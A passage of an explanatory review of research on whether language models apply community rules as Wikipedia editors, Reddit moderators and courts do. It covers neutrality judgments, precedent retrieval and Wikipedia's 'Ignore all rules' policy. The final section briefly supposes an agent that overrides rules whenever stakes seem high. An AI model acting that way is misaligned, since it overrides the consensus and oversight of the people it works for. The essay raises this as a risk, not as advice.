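A few studies use trained readers instead. *Judge AI* (2026) compared a GPT model's explanations in an appeal case with those of judges and law students. The model mentioned precedent 99 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. It never mentioned public policy (the wider effects of a ruling), while 16 per cent of the judges and 63 per cent of the students did. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues had three law-trained readers classify the philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Leading models agreed with these readers almost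 as often as the readers agreed with one another. But when the models had to predict an unnamed justice's answer from a profile of that justice's philosophy, they were right 83 per cent of the time for majority opinions and only 41 per cent for dissents.

Lawyers belong to a community whose practice is different from Wikipedia's. A model that matched the general public perfectly would probably misunderstand "original research" and accept the sentence about the new head teacher and the rise in enrolment, even though an experienced editor would remove it.

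## Given only the written policy, do models decide as the community does?

Experienced Wikipedia editors leave a record that researchers can compare with a model's judgments. When an editor rewrites a sentence and cites the neutrality policy, the old version shows what the editor thought broke the policy, and the new version shows what they thought would satisfy it.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy, "neutral point of view", is one of its three core content policies. It requires editors to avoid stating opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, avoid judgmental language, and indicate how prominent opposing views are. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given this text apply it as editors do. They looked only at biased wording, not at whether an article gives each view its fair share of space.

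### Telling a biased sentence from its correction

Ashkinaze and colleagues used the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had assembled from edits made between 2004 and 2019. It pairs passages that editors changed for neutrality with the replacements. The team asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label 300 passages, half of them biased originals and half corrected versions, as "biased" or "neutral". Guessing would get 50 per cent right. The best combination of model and prompt got 64 per cent, and the average was 58, even though models train on Wikipedia and may have seen some of these passages.

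More detailed prompts hardly helped. The simplest prompt relied on the model's existing understanding of neutrality, another quoted Wikipedia's guidelines, and a third added a description of the kinds of biased language in the corpus. Half of the runs also included ten labelled examples on the same topic. None of these additions made a statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve it either. With 300 passages, each score has a margin of error of nearly six points, so the test would have detected a large improvement from the policy text but could have missed a small one.

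The models also erred in opposite directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many of them neutral and GPT-4 made both errors about equally. All three had the same prompts and passages, so each seems to have applied a different standard of neutrality. With examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called only 59 per cent biased, but its accuracy barely changed.

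Models did best on passages with a conspicuous word of praise or blame, such as "brilliant", but they sometimes objected to such a word when the passage was only reporting that someone else had used it. One passage said that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 called this "an opinion stated as a fact". The policy does forbid stating opinions as facts, but the passage attributed this opinion to the advertisement.

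### What GPT-4 changed and what editors changed

In a second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 passages that editors had identified as biased. It rewrote each one under four conditions, which varied whether it first criticised the passage under the policy (as in constitutional AI) and whether it was told to change only what was necessary.

On average, GPT-4 removed 79 per cent of the words that the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37 per cent of the words that GPT-4 did. Excluding very common words such as "the", GPT-4 made about 14 changes to a passage, while an editor made about four. GPT-4 mostly added words, whereas editors mostly deleted them. The most restrained combination of instructions raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' to 47 per cent, but GPT-4 then removed only 67 per cent of the words that the editors had removed.

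Some of the extra changes were harmless tidying, but not all. An editor had deleted "noted" from "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", but one of GPT-4's versions described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and just as flattering. Another passage began "Unfortunately" and said that people in Java rarely used a certain language because they thought it was outdated. The editor changed one word. GPT-4 also replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", so someone would have to check whether the source supported the new claim.

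Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 paid participants in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without revealing which was which. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70 per cent of the time and as more fluent 61 per cent. In a pilot that let people call the two versions equally neutral, they did so in 21 per cent of cases, but they still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editor's.

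### Why readers and editors can disagree

Part of the explanation is probably that GPT-4 corrected grammar and clumsy phrasing that the editors had left alone. A reader who sees two versions of an awkward sentence may well find the smoother one fairer. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the models towards wording that most people like, and most people in this experiment weren't Wikipedia editors.

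The participants also judged a passage on its own, whereas an editor changes an article that other people wrote and are watching. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a column by Bayer and Bri in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Bri suggests that editors may keep their changes small to stay on good terms with earlier authors, even when a bolder rewrite would be more neutral. If so, a model can't learn from the neutrality policy how much to change, because the policy doesn't include this reason for restraint.

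The readers may sometimes have been right. For example, one passage stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version, which follows the policy more closely.

Editors who use models describe faults that a test of neutral wording can't reveal. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 of these editors, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. The editors complained of promotional phrases such as "it's one of the best", which break the neutrality policy unless a reliable source supports them. They had also seen models cite junk commercial sites and invent references and facts, which breaks the policies on verifiability and original research.

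The experienced editors dealt with this by checking the claims and rewriting heavily. One, with 20 years of editing, could quickly accept or reject a suggestion but expected a new user to "just accept, accept, accept". A newcomer similarly reported reading ChatGPT's text several times without being able to tell which parts were unwanted, until another editor pointed them out. An experienced editor, however, received warm praise for copy-editing that ChatGPT had done. Text from the same kind of model therefore fared very differently depending on who had screened it. The 16 interviewees had all chosen to use models, so we can't tell from their interviews how common these faults are.

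### Newer models on the same kind of task

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now. *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, Clarkson University, 2026) tested three Claude models from two generations on 400 sentences from the same corpus. It used four prompts, starting with a bare question and adding more guidance each time. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model labelled correctly.

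| | Question only | With a summary of the policy | With explanations too | With examples too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 63.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 51.8 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.0 |

The best score, 69 per cent, is about five points above the best in the earlier study, but this isn't clear evidence of progress because the samples and prompts differed and each score has a margin of error of about five points. Stronger models have appeared since Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, so 69 per cent should not be taken as an upper limit. Still, two years of general improvement between GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.5 left the problem far from solved.

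The policy text did matter for Sonnet 4.5. Asked only whether a sentence was biased, it flagged 22 of the 400 sentences. With the policy and explanations, it flagged 197, and almost 70 per cent of its flags still matched the editors' changes. It seems to have learned from the text how readily Wikipedia's editors object to a sentence. Even so, it missed 64 of the 201 biased sentences and flagged 60 of the 199 neutral ones.

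Claude 3 Haiku erred in the other direction. With the policy summary, it caught 94 per cent of the biased sentences but flagged so many neutral ones that its accuracy was only 56 per cent. Adding the policy to a model's instructions may therefore make the model stricter without making it better at applying the policy.

Ahamed and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with editors on 64 per cent of medical sentences but only 27 per cent of political ones. They suggest that the model misclassifies confident clinical language as bias. This explanation is plausible, since political bias often shows in loaded words, but the sample had only 14 medical sentences.

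### Choosing the rule a moderator chose

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is one rule in one community. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,989 Reddit communities, each with its own rules. They searched for comments in which a moderator told someone which rule they had broken, then used software to match the moderator's words to the community's list of rules. This produced 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules.

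Each violating comment is paired with another from the same discussion that drew no response from a moderator. A model sees the two separately, each time with the community's description and rules, and has to pick the rule that the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken". Because the two comments share a topic and often part of a conversation, a model can't do well just by noticing that the discussion is heated.

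GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, got 55 per cent right when given only the comment, the description and the rules. Adding the preceding discussion, the original post and labels showing who wrote what raised this to 57.7 per cent. The best of three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL reached 52.4 per cent. A program that always answered "No rules broken" would get 50 per cent.

That comparison makes GPT-5.2 look slightly more useless than it was, because the program would never catch anyone. GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43 per cent of the violating comments, usually from a list of several, and cleared 72 per cent of the others. The false alarms would still be a serious problem for moderators. If five comments in every hundred broke a rule, a model with these error rates would name the right rule for about two of them and wrongly accuse about 27 innocent people. (The real number would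 probably be lower, since Kachwala and colleagues deliberately chose innocent comments that resembled the guilty ones.)

GPT-5.2 did best on rules that nearly every community has, scoring 69 per cent on civility and 63 per cent on self-promotion. It scored below 50 per cent on rules about relevance, evidence and low-effort comments. The low score on the last of these is unsurprising, because members learn what counts as "low-effort" mostly from removals.

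One error shows a problem with the test. In a discussion about a hotel in Santa Monica, a commenter told another user, "You must work for Dell", and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited a more specific rule against accusing people of being paid shills. A moderator would probably consider GPT-5.2's answer reasonable, or at least half right, but the test counts only whether the model predicted the rule the moderator cited.

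More recent results are no better when the system has only the rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. On almost the same set of comments, Jev got 48.4 per cent right and Laya 35.8 per cent. Jev reached 53.6 per cent when it also saw similar past cases. In a separate test on Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories, Jev recognised 98 per cent of the violations from the policy text but put only 28 per cent in the right category.

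Models can also be trained on moderation decisions. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, and gave them each community's full list of rules. These models beat earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules that were not in the training data.

### Recognising what a community likes

Moderators' decisions show what a community rejects, but a newcomer also has to learn what it values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as science, gaming and politics. It treated a comment as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above the 95th percentile for its community, and compared valued comments with those below the 70th. The models saw a description of the community but not its full rules, so the study tested their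 grasp of local taste more than their ability to apply a policy.

Goyal and colleagues' main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.58 with a plain prompt and 0.62 when it also saw the comment being answered, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini did worse. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, scored 0.74 when they trained a separate copy on each community's past comments. Asking the larger models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

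With plain prompts, the large models missed more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it tended to reject short jokes, swearing and references only members would understand, which people in gaming communities often enjoyed. In stricter communities such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes accepted confident answers that members considered wrong or too thin.

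The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem. The question in the prompt was whether a comment was in the top 5 per cent, but half of the comments in the test were. A sensible reader who took the question literally would say no most of the time. Training on the community's own comments still gives better AUROC results, which are less open to this objection.

Upvotes are also an imperfect record of what a community values. An early comment has more time to collect votes, a prominent one has more readers, and people tend to upvote comments that others have already upvoted. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so a model might be wrong because tastes have changed since.

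### How often moderators disagree

We shouldn't expect a model to match every decision if moderators disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues analysed five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They called a case disputed if different moderators took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 per cent of all actions.

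Many of these disputes were between people and simple bots. In 87 per cent of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on its list of terms for a banned topic.

It is less clear how often humans contradict one another. Alipour and colleagues report that 54 per cent of the disputed cases involved only humans, but that only 8 per cent of the disputed sequences began and ended with a human. These figures are inconsistent, because every dispute among humans begins and ends with one. If the lower figure is right, humans overruled other humans in only about one case in a hundred. But the logs record a disagreement only when a second moderator acts, not when a moderator disagrees and leaves the decision alone, so they can't be used to estimate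 how often two moderators would agree if both judged every case independently.

The researchers then gave six models a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, along with each community's description and rules. The models were two sizes each of Llama and Qwen, plus Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The score was macro-F1, which weights approvals and removals equally and is about 0.5 for random guessing. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans. It scored 0.59 where a human had reversed a bot, since these were often easy cases that the bot had got wrong.

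Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder, and that better models may not be enough. But they measured difficulty from the text of the comment alone, and a moderator may also know the thread and the person's history. The same Llama model scored only about 0.51 on undisputed cases involving bots. Some automated removals depend on things like the age of an account, which a model can't learn from the comment.

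### Whether one decision speaks for the community

All these tests treat a single recorded outcome as the right answer. On Wikipedia, that outcome is usually one editor's change, and even an undisputed change may have survived only because few people noticed it. The corpus used in both neutrality studies doesn't even record whether the editor's change survived. The clinic that "treats" many conditions would count as a neutral example, and a model that called it biased would lose a point.

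Reddit's records have different gaps. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, around 40 per cent of the comments were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so a removal might have nothing to do with what the comment said. For disputed cases, they treated the last action as correct because it lasted. In *PluRule*, a comment counts as compliant if no moderator replied to it, though perhaps no moderator read it. Kachwala and colleagues checked 100 of their violation labels by hand and found 96 correct, which shows that they had understood what the moderators wrote, but not that other moderators would have agreed. They also matched decisions from as early as 2005 to rules from November 2025.

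Bad labels lower a model's score, and it is possible to estimate by how much. Suppose a panel of experienced editors would agree with a share *q* of the recorded labels, and with a share *a* of the model's answers. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model will match the recorded labels in a share

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

of cases, because it also scores a point when it and the label are both wrong. If the panel rejected 15 per cent of the labels, Sonnet 4.5's 69 per cent would correspond to about 77 per cent agreement with the panel. For the true figure to be 95 per cent, the panel would have to reject almost 30 per cent of the labels.

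So poor records could explain some of the gap between models and editors, but they would have to be very poor to explain all of it. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of Wikipedia editors would be the ideal comparison, though hard to recruit. They cite an earlier experiment in which ordinary people picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37 per cent of the time, so the task is hard for outsiders. No one yet knows how well experienced editors would do on the sentences that GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.5 got wrong.

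## Do past decisions teach models what the policy text leaves out?

A model that misjudges a community's cases from the written policy might do better if it could also see how the community decided similar ones. Several research teams have tried this, mostly on social media, where moderators leave large records of their decisions. Past cases often help, sometimes by a lot, but it is harder to tell why. A model may have learned the community's reasons, or only which outcomes are common there. It may also just copy the decision from the old case that looks most similar, which would go wrong whenever the two cases differ in a way that matters.

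### Case law grounding

The procedure that Chen and Zhang call case law grounding has three steps. Software first searches the community's records for the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a model then marks each as a precedent or as a case that doesn't apply because it differs in some critical way. Finally, a formula assigns the new case the most common outcome among the precedents. If there is a tie, or if none of the 15 applies, the new case gets the same outcome as the closest case.

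Suppose someone advertises a chat server in a gaming forum. The model marks nine of the 15 old comments as precedents. The moderators had removed seven of those nine and kept two, so the answer is "remove". The model never sees the forum's rules, and nobody asks it whether the comment should stay.

Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with judging from written guidelines alone, in five groups. Three were the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels). A decision there counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done. The other two groups rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the group's average rating. People in one group had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, while people in the other had also been targets. The study had 95 participants, and GPT-4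 Turbo judged the same cases by both methods.

Case law grounding was significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model. In r/AmItheAsshole the gains were 3.3 and 10.6 points, which could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that moderators there let most ambiguous comments stand, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. The human samples were small. Participants from r/Coronavirus all judged the same ten comments, so a gain of 23.3 points there means about two more correct answers per person.

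The gain for people depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the cases, each person also gave a free verdict, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In four groups these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines, although the formula did much better using the same people's markings. (In r/AmItheAsshole it was the free verdicts that beat the guideline-based ones, by 20 points.) So reading 15 relevant cases seems to have taught most people little about the community's standard. They could recognise which cases were alike, and the formula reached its verdicts by counting the outcomes of those cases.

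The model didn't decide the verdict itself, because the 15 cases together wouldn't fit into its input. Instead, it marked which cases were relevant, and those cases voted. Its instructions counted a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, which is a low bar. The model also saw each case's outcome while judging relevance, so it could have favoured precedents whose outcome it already preferred. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of a simpler program that lets all 15 cases vote, but they report no statistical test comparing the two, so it is hard to say how much the model's judgement contributed.

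### Five cases added to the same rules

That study compared cases with rules, so it can't show what cases add for a system that already has the rules. Mazzoni and Failla designed their experiments to answer this. Their two systems, Jev and Laya, are System One Models, named after the psychological term for fast, unreflective judgement. Instead of a written answer, each returns a choice, a probability and a separate confidence score, without giving reasons.

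In each test, the system had to name the rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none. Two tests used Reddit comments from the PluRule benchmark, and the third used Facebook's hate-speech policy. The system always had the full list of rules to choose from, and in one condition it also had the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers.

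| | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six large Reddit communities** | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| **Full Reddit test set** | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| **Facebook hate-speech policy** | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points on the three tests, before rounding. Laya lost a little on one test, gained a little on another and gained about nine points on the third, where its score had been very low. Even Jev's scores are modest. It scored 53.6 on the full Reddit test set, barely above the 50 per cent it would get by always answering "no rules broken".

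Jev probably gained more in the six large communities because it had more past cases to draw on there. Mazzoni and Failla also report results by type of rule, using a fuller version of the prompts. For rules outside the common types, the five retrieved cases included one decided under the right rule 63 per cent of the time, and accuracy rose by nine points. For rules against low-effort comments, they included one only 19 per cent of the time, and accuracy didn't change. That result is weak evidence because it rests on just 21 pairs of comments, but it is discouraging that past cases didn't help with the rules that seem to need them most.

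### What Jev learned from the cases

In the six large communities, Jev named the right rule for 37 per cent of the violations when it had only the rules, and for 62 per cent when it also had cases. It cleared 68 per cent of the innocent comments both times. The cases did more than make Jev stricter or more lenient, because a system that had only learned how often moderators remove comments would have improved on one kind of comment and got worse on the other.

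Some of the gain came from learning which rules moderators enforce. In another condition, Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev no cases but shortened the list to rules that appeared in the community's recorded decisions. The shorter list alone raised Jev's accuracy in the six communities from 52.7 to 59.3 per cent, about half the gain that the cases had produced. Adding cases to the shorter list raised accuracy to 67.5 per cent, so the cases also contained information missing from the list.

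The past cases may have helped Jev mostly by giving it similar sentences to match. In one version of the Facebook test, Jev saw five past cases but no written policy, and an arbitrary code replaced each policy's name. Jev could see that a sentence resembled others with the same code, but not what the policy prohibited. It scored 52.5 per cent. With readable names instead of codes it scored 50.9, and with the written policies added as well it scored 50.8. In these versions Jev could choose only among the policies in the five cases (or no violation), which made the task easier. But if its success had depended on understanding the policies, their names and text should have helped.

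Resemblance to past cases is often a good guide, because comments that break a rule for the same reason tend to use similar words. It would be a worse guide to deletion debates on Wikipedia, because two articles about schools can read almost identically even when one school has been covered in three independent newspaper reports and the other only in three press releases.

### When similar examples mislead

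A study of newer language models found that past cases helped them no more than a detailed policy did. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave models either Bluesky's full policy or examples of earlier decisions, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding violations without raising false alarms. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the policy and 0.42 with the examples. Running costs with the examples were 2.7 times as high for Gemini and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6.

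These results may differ from the Reddit results partly because of who decided the right answers. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts themselves, using Bluesky's definitions, whereas the Reddit tests used moderators' actual decisions. Past decisions can reveal a community's unwritten habits, but knowing those habits won't raise a model's score if researchers set the answers by applying the written labels.

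Models in this study did best with typical examples, close to the average post of their kind. They did much worse with examples chosen for their similarity to the new post, because they then flagged too many posts, often as rude. The way the researchers selected the examples may explain this, so the problem may not affect every method that retrieves similar cases. For every new post, they retrieved the ten most similar violations of each type but added only ten harmless posts, which they hadn't chosen for similarity. The model therefore saw dozens of similar violations with each harmless post, although fewer than 3 per cent of random posts broke a rule.

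Mazzoni and Failla used text versions of most of the same posts, and gave Jev the five nearest ones as examples, whether they were safe or unsafe. Its accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.7 per cent. But a balanced choice of examples isn't always enough. On a different set of posts, labelled offensive or normal, Laya classified 61 per cent as offensive without examples and 97 per cent with them, and its accuracy fell from 56 to 43 per cent.

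### Extracting criteria that nobody wrote down

Another approach is to infer the unwritten criteria from past removals and put them in a form that people can inspect. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used about 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large Reddit communities removed in 2016 and 2017 to train a separate classifier for each community to tell removed comments from others. During training, the classifier splits a comment into two pieces, scores each piece alone and combines the scores. Afterwards it can score even a short phrase, so the paper could tabulate how strongly each phrase predicts removal in each community.

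Some entries make sense only with local knowledge. In r/politics, "do you speak english" scored 0.94 out of 1, against an average of 0.59 across communities, because users there were accusing one another of being Russian spies. In r/Games, place names such as "Utah" scored unusually high, probably because of strict enforcement of the rule against going off topic. The names of games and their makers also scored high, and the researchers read the removed comments and found that many criticised the companies.

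A phrase can predict removal without being the reason for it. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" scored high, probably because the community forbids separate threads for questions about people's own teams. Those questions are allowed in the right thread, but the data didn't record which thread a comment came from. In another test, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude generate 50 neutral comments containing the word "mod" (short for moderator), and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. The researchers also checked real comments because the generated ones may have seemed unnatural.

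In about a sixth of communities, moderators had removed more than 90 per cent of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". The researchers took this as a sign that many communities tolerate little talk about moderators. But they had balanced the data so that half of all comments were removed, while the real share on Reddit is about 5 per cent. At that share, a 90 per cent removal rate for comments mentioning "mod" falls to about a third, so a classifier that removed all of them would mostly remove comments that moderators would leave alone.

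The same study compared these classifiers with ChatGPT. A conventional classifier trained on each community's removals had an average F1 of 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when the prompt included only the community's name and 0.68 when it also included the official rules. Adding the rules did help in some communities, raising the score in r/Games from 0.57 to 0.70. Kim and colleagues conclude that the specific criteria often aren't clear from the official rules, but they also changed the question. They asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete the comment when they gave it only the name, and whether the rules prohibited the comment when they included them. The test compares answers with what moderators did, which favours the first question.

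### Predicting a deletion from the votes

In an earlier study, *WiDe-analysis*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) collected about 18,500 Wikipedia deletion debates from January 2023 to July 2024. They trained models to predict a debate's outcome from the whole discussion, with eight possible outcomes such as "keep", "merge" and "no consensus". The best model was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always answering "delete".

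Participants in these debates usually begin with a recommendation in bold, such as "**Delete**". Closers aren't supposed to count these like votes, but most debates end the way most participants wanted, so a model can do well by counting them. Mayfield and Black had earlier found that even the first few recommendations strongly predict the result. When Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke hid the bold words, the best accuracy fell only to 73 per cent. The models may still have been picking up votes rather than following the arguments, because a comment like "just a junk article, not notable" reveals the writer's vote without the bold word.

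The results for each outcome fit this explanation. With the votes visible, the best model had an F1 of 0.90 for "delete" but only 0.34 for "no consensus", where participants are divided and the closer has to weigh what they wrote. A better test of understanding would use only debates where the closer ruled against the majority.

### Distinguishing and overruling

Lawyers use precedents in ways that matching similar cases and counting can't reproduce, so legal tests come closer to measuring whether models understand reasons. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish a precedent. They generated pairs of trade-secret disputes, each described by four factors, as in the reason model. All the models correctly listed every difference that might weaken the precedent. The models then had to use rules in the prompt to identify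 which differences were significant.

Under those rules, a difference isn't significant if something else in the new case supports the same underlying point. Suppose editors kept an article about a theatre company because of two newspaper reports, and a second company has no newspaper reports but has a chapter in a history of regional theatre. The chapter also shows independent coverage, so a closer shouldn't distinguish the earlier case because the reports are missing. Five models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, found exactly the right set of significant differences in only 11 to 34 per cent of pairs of cases, and a sixth model, which doesn't reason first, found it in none.

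An answer was marked wrong if any item in it was wrong, and the models tested date from 2025. Newer models would probably do better, because the task is essentially a logic puzzle with every rule supplied. But real cases don't come with a list of factors, and similar wording can make two factors hard to tell apart. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals inside models that correspond to legal factors, gives the example of reverse engineering in trade-secret law. One factor is whether someone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and another is whether the defendant actually did. Judgments about either factor would use much the same words.

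Recognising that a court has overruled a precedent ought to be easier, since the later court often says so. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones, using 236 pairs of cases. When asked which case or cases a decision had overruled, GPT-5 was fully right 71 per cent of the time. Some errors were partial, such as naming only one of two overruled cases, but others named a case the court had only mentioned. When asked whether the decision had overruled a particular case, GPT-5 was right 75 per cent of the time and wrongly said no for 55 of the 236 pairs. Its accuracy at naming overruled cases was 82 per cent for those overruled since 1954 but 35 per cent for those overruled before 1882, though there were only 17 of the older ones.

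Later courts weaken a precedent more often than they overrule it. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the paragraphs in which one case discusses another, and asked whether the later court had invalidated the earlier case, criticised it, limited or distinguished it, noted a conflict, or merely cited it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.1 per cent. But "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, so always giving that answer would score 65 per cent. Gemini missed nine of the 30 invalidated precedents. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores of three of the four models, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the examples at random.

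### When the stored cases are out of date

Case law grounding treats every past decision as still correct. Chen and Zhang checked that the written rules of their Reddit communities hadn't changed significantly during the study period, so their results apply only to communities with stable rules. The classifiers trained on removals have a similar limitation. In their 2016 and 2017 data, the word "Trump" scored 0.79 on average and 1.00 in r/Games, and there is no reason to expect moderators to stay that sensitive to it.

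A short calculation shows how long an old practice could survive in such a system. Suppose that similar cases arise at a steady rate and that the archive holds *T* years of decisions from before a change. After another *t* years, the new practice accounts for a share

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

of the archive. If the search ignores dates, the 15 retrieved cases will contain about the same share, and the new practice won't have a majority until *t* exceeds *T*. With ten years of debates in which editors kept secondary schools, only one or two of the 15 cases would reflect the new practice a year after the 2017 closing. The system would usually go on answering "keep" until about 2027, even if editors had followed the closing from the first day. The model could prevent this by marking the older cases as no longer applicable, but Chen and Zhang's prompt gave it only the text of each case and the decision,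 not the date.

An operator could delete all the decisions made before the change, but this would discard some that might still be sound, such as a ruling that a certain local newspaper is independent of the school it writes about. Retrieving the 2017 closing statement along with the cases would be better, because the model could then see which reason no longer applied. However, a search for text resembling an article about a small-town school may not find the statement, because it discusses sources, bias and deletion in general. Even if the search finds it, the model still has to work out which of the retrieved cases it affects, and the overruling tests suggest that 2025 models would often have got this wrong.

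Written policy is easier to keep current than training on past decisions, because an operator can replace one paragraph in the model's instructions on the day the community changes its mind. Majumdar and colleagues suggest this as a possible advantage of instructions, but they leave open how such a change would affect a model's actual decisions.

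## Can agents tell when a rule should be set aside?

An agent may have the current rule and every relevant precedent and still face a case where following the rule would make things worse. Wikipedia's "Ignore all rules" policy addresses such cases: "If a rule prevents you from improving or maintaining Wikipedia, ignore it." An editor who invokes the policy can accept that the rule's text covers the case and still make an exception.

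### From a joke to a policy

Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger wrote the first version of "Ignore all rules" on 6 February 2001, a few weeks after the site opened. It told people to ignore the rules and carry on if rules made them "nervous and depressed". Sanger explains in *Repeal "Ignore all rules"* that this was a joke, meant to encourage polite, orderly people who liked the idea of the encyclopedia but hesitated to change a stranger's words without permission.

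Today's wording is stricter, because the exception has to help the encyclopedia and not just the nervous editor. Editors often disagree about what helps, so they also limit who can make the final decision. The Wikipedia essay *Ignore all rules, except for the one about consensus* advises against ignoring a consensus even when you are sure you are improving an article. An exception also has to convince other editors if it is to last, because they can revert it. The Wikipedia essay for beginners *Ignoring all rules* says that the policy allows things that go against a rule's wording but keep to its essence.

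Suppose editors have agreed to leave a disputed paragraph alone until their discussion ends. One of them notices that a link in it now leads to a site that steals passwords, removes the link and explains why on the talk page. The agreement forbids this edit, but it was meant to stop people fighting over the wording, and removing the link takes no side in that fight. Anyone can check the link and restore it if the editor was wrong.

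Suppose the editor who knows from a visit that the school opened in 1925 cites "Ignore all rules" to add that date. Nobody else can check it. If others remove the date and the editor keeps putting it back, the editor is overriding a consensus, and the policy doesn't justify that.

Some uses are harder to judge. Sanger quotes an editor who thought the COVID-19 pandemic justified ignoring the rules, because an article that corrected one misinformed reader might save a life. Sanger replies that life-and-death information especially needs careful checking. Both argue from the same high stakes, so an agent that had learned simply to bend rules when the stakes are high would side with the editor without realizing it.

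Sanger now wants Wikipedia to repeal the policy. The Signpost covered this proposal and his other planned reforms in October 2025. He argues that the policy no longer protects newcomers, and that established editors use it to excuse arbitrary decisions in their own favour. His evidence is mostly what several people have told him. He also cites a 2014 magazine article whose writer had seen editors cite rules at length, then declare "Ignore all rules!" when opponents cited the same rules back.

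Citing the policy seems to help, at least in deletion debates. According to a summary that Sanger quotes, Joyce, Pike and Butler found in 2012 that articles were more likely to be kept if someone cited the policy for keeping them, and more likely to be deleted if someone cited it for deleting them. But when an administrator cited it for deletion, the article was more likely to be kept. This last finding doesn't fit Sanger's view that insiders get their way, although his complaint also covers disputes outside deletion debates.

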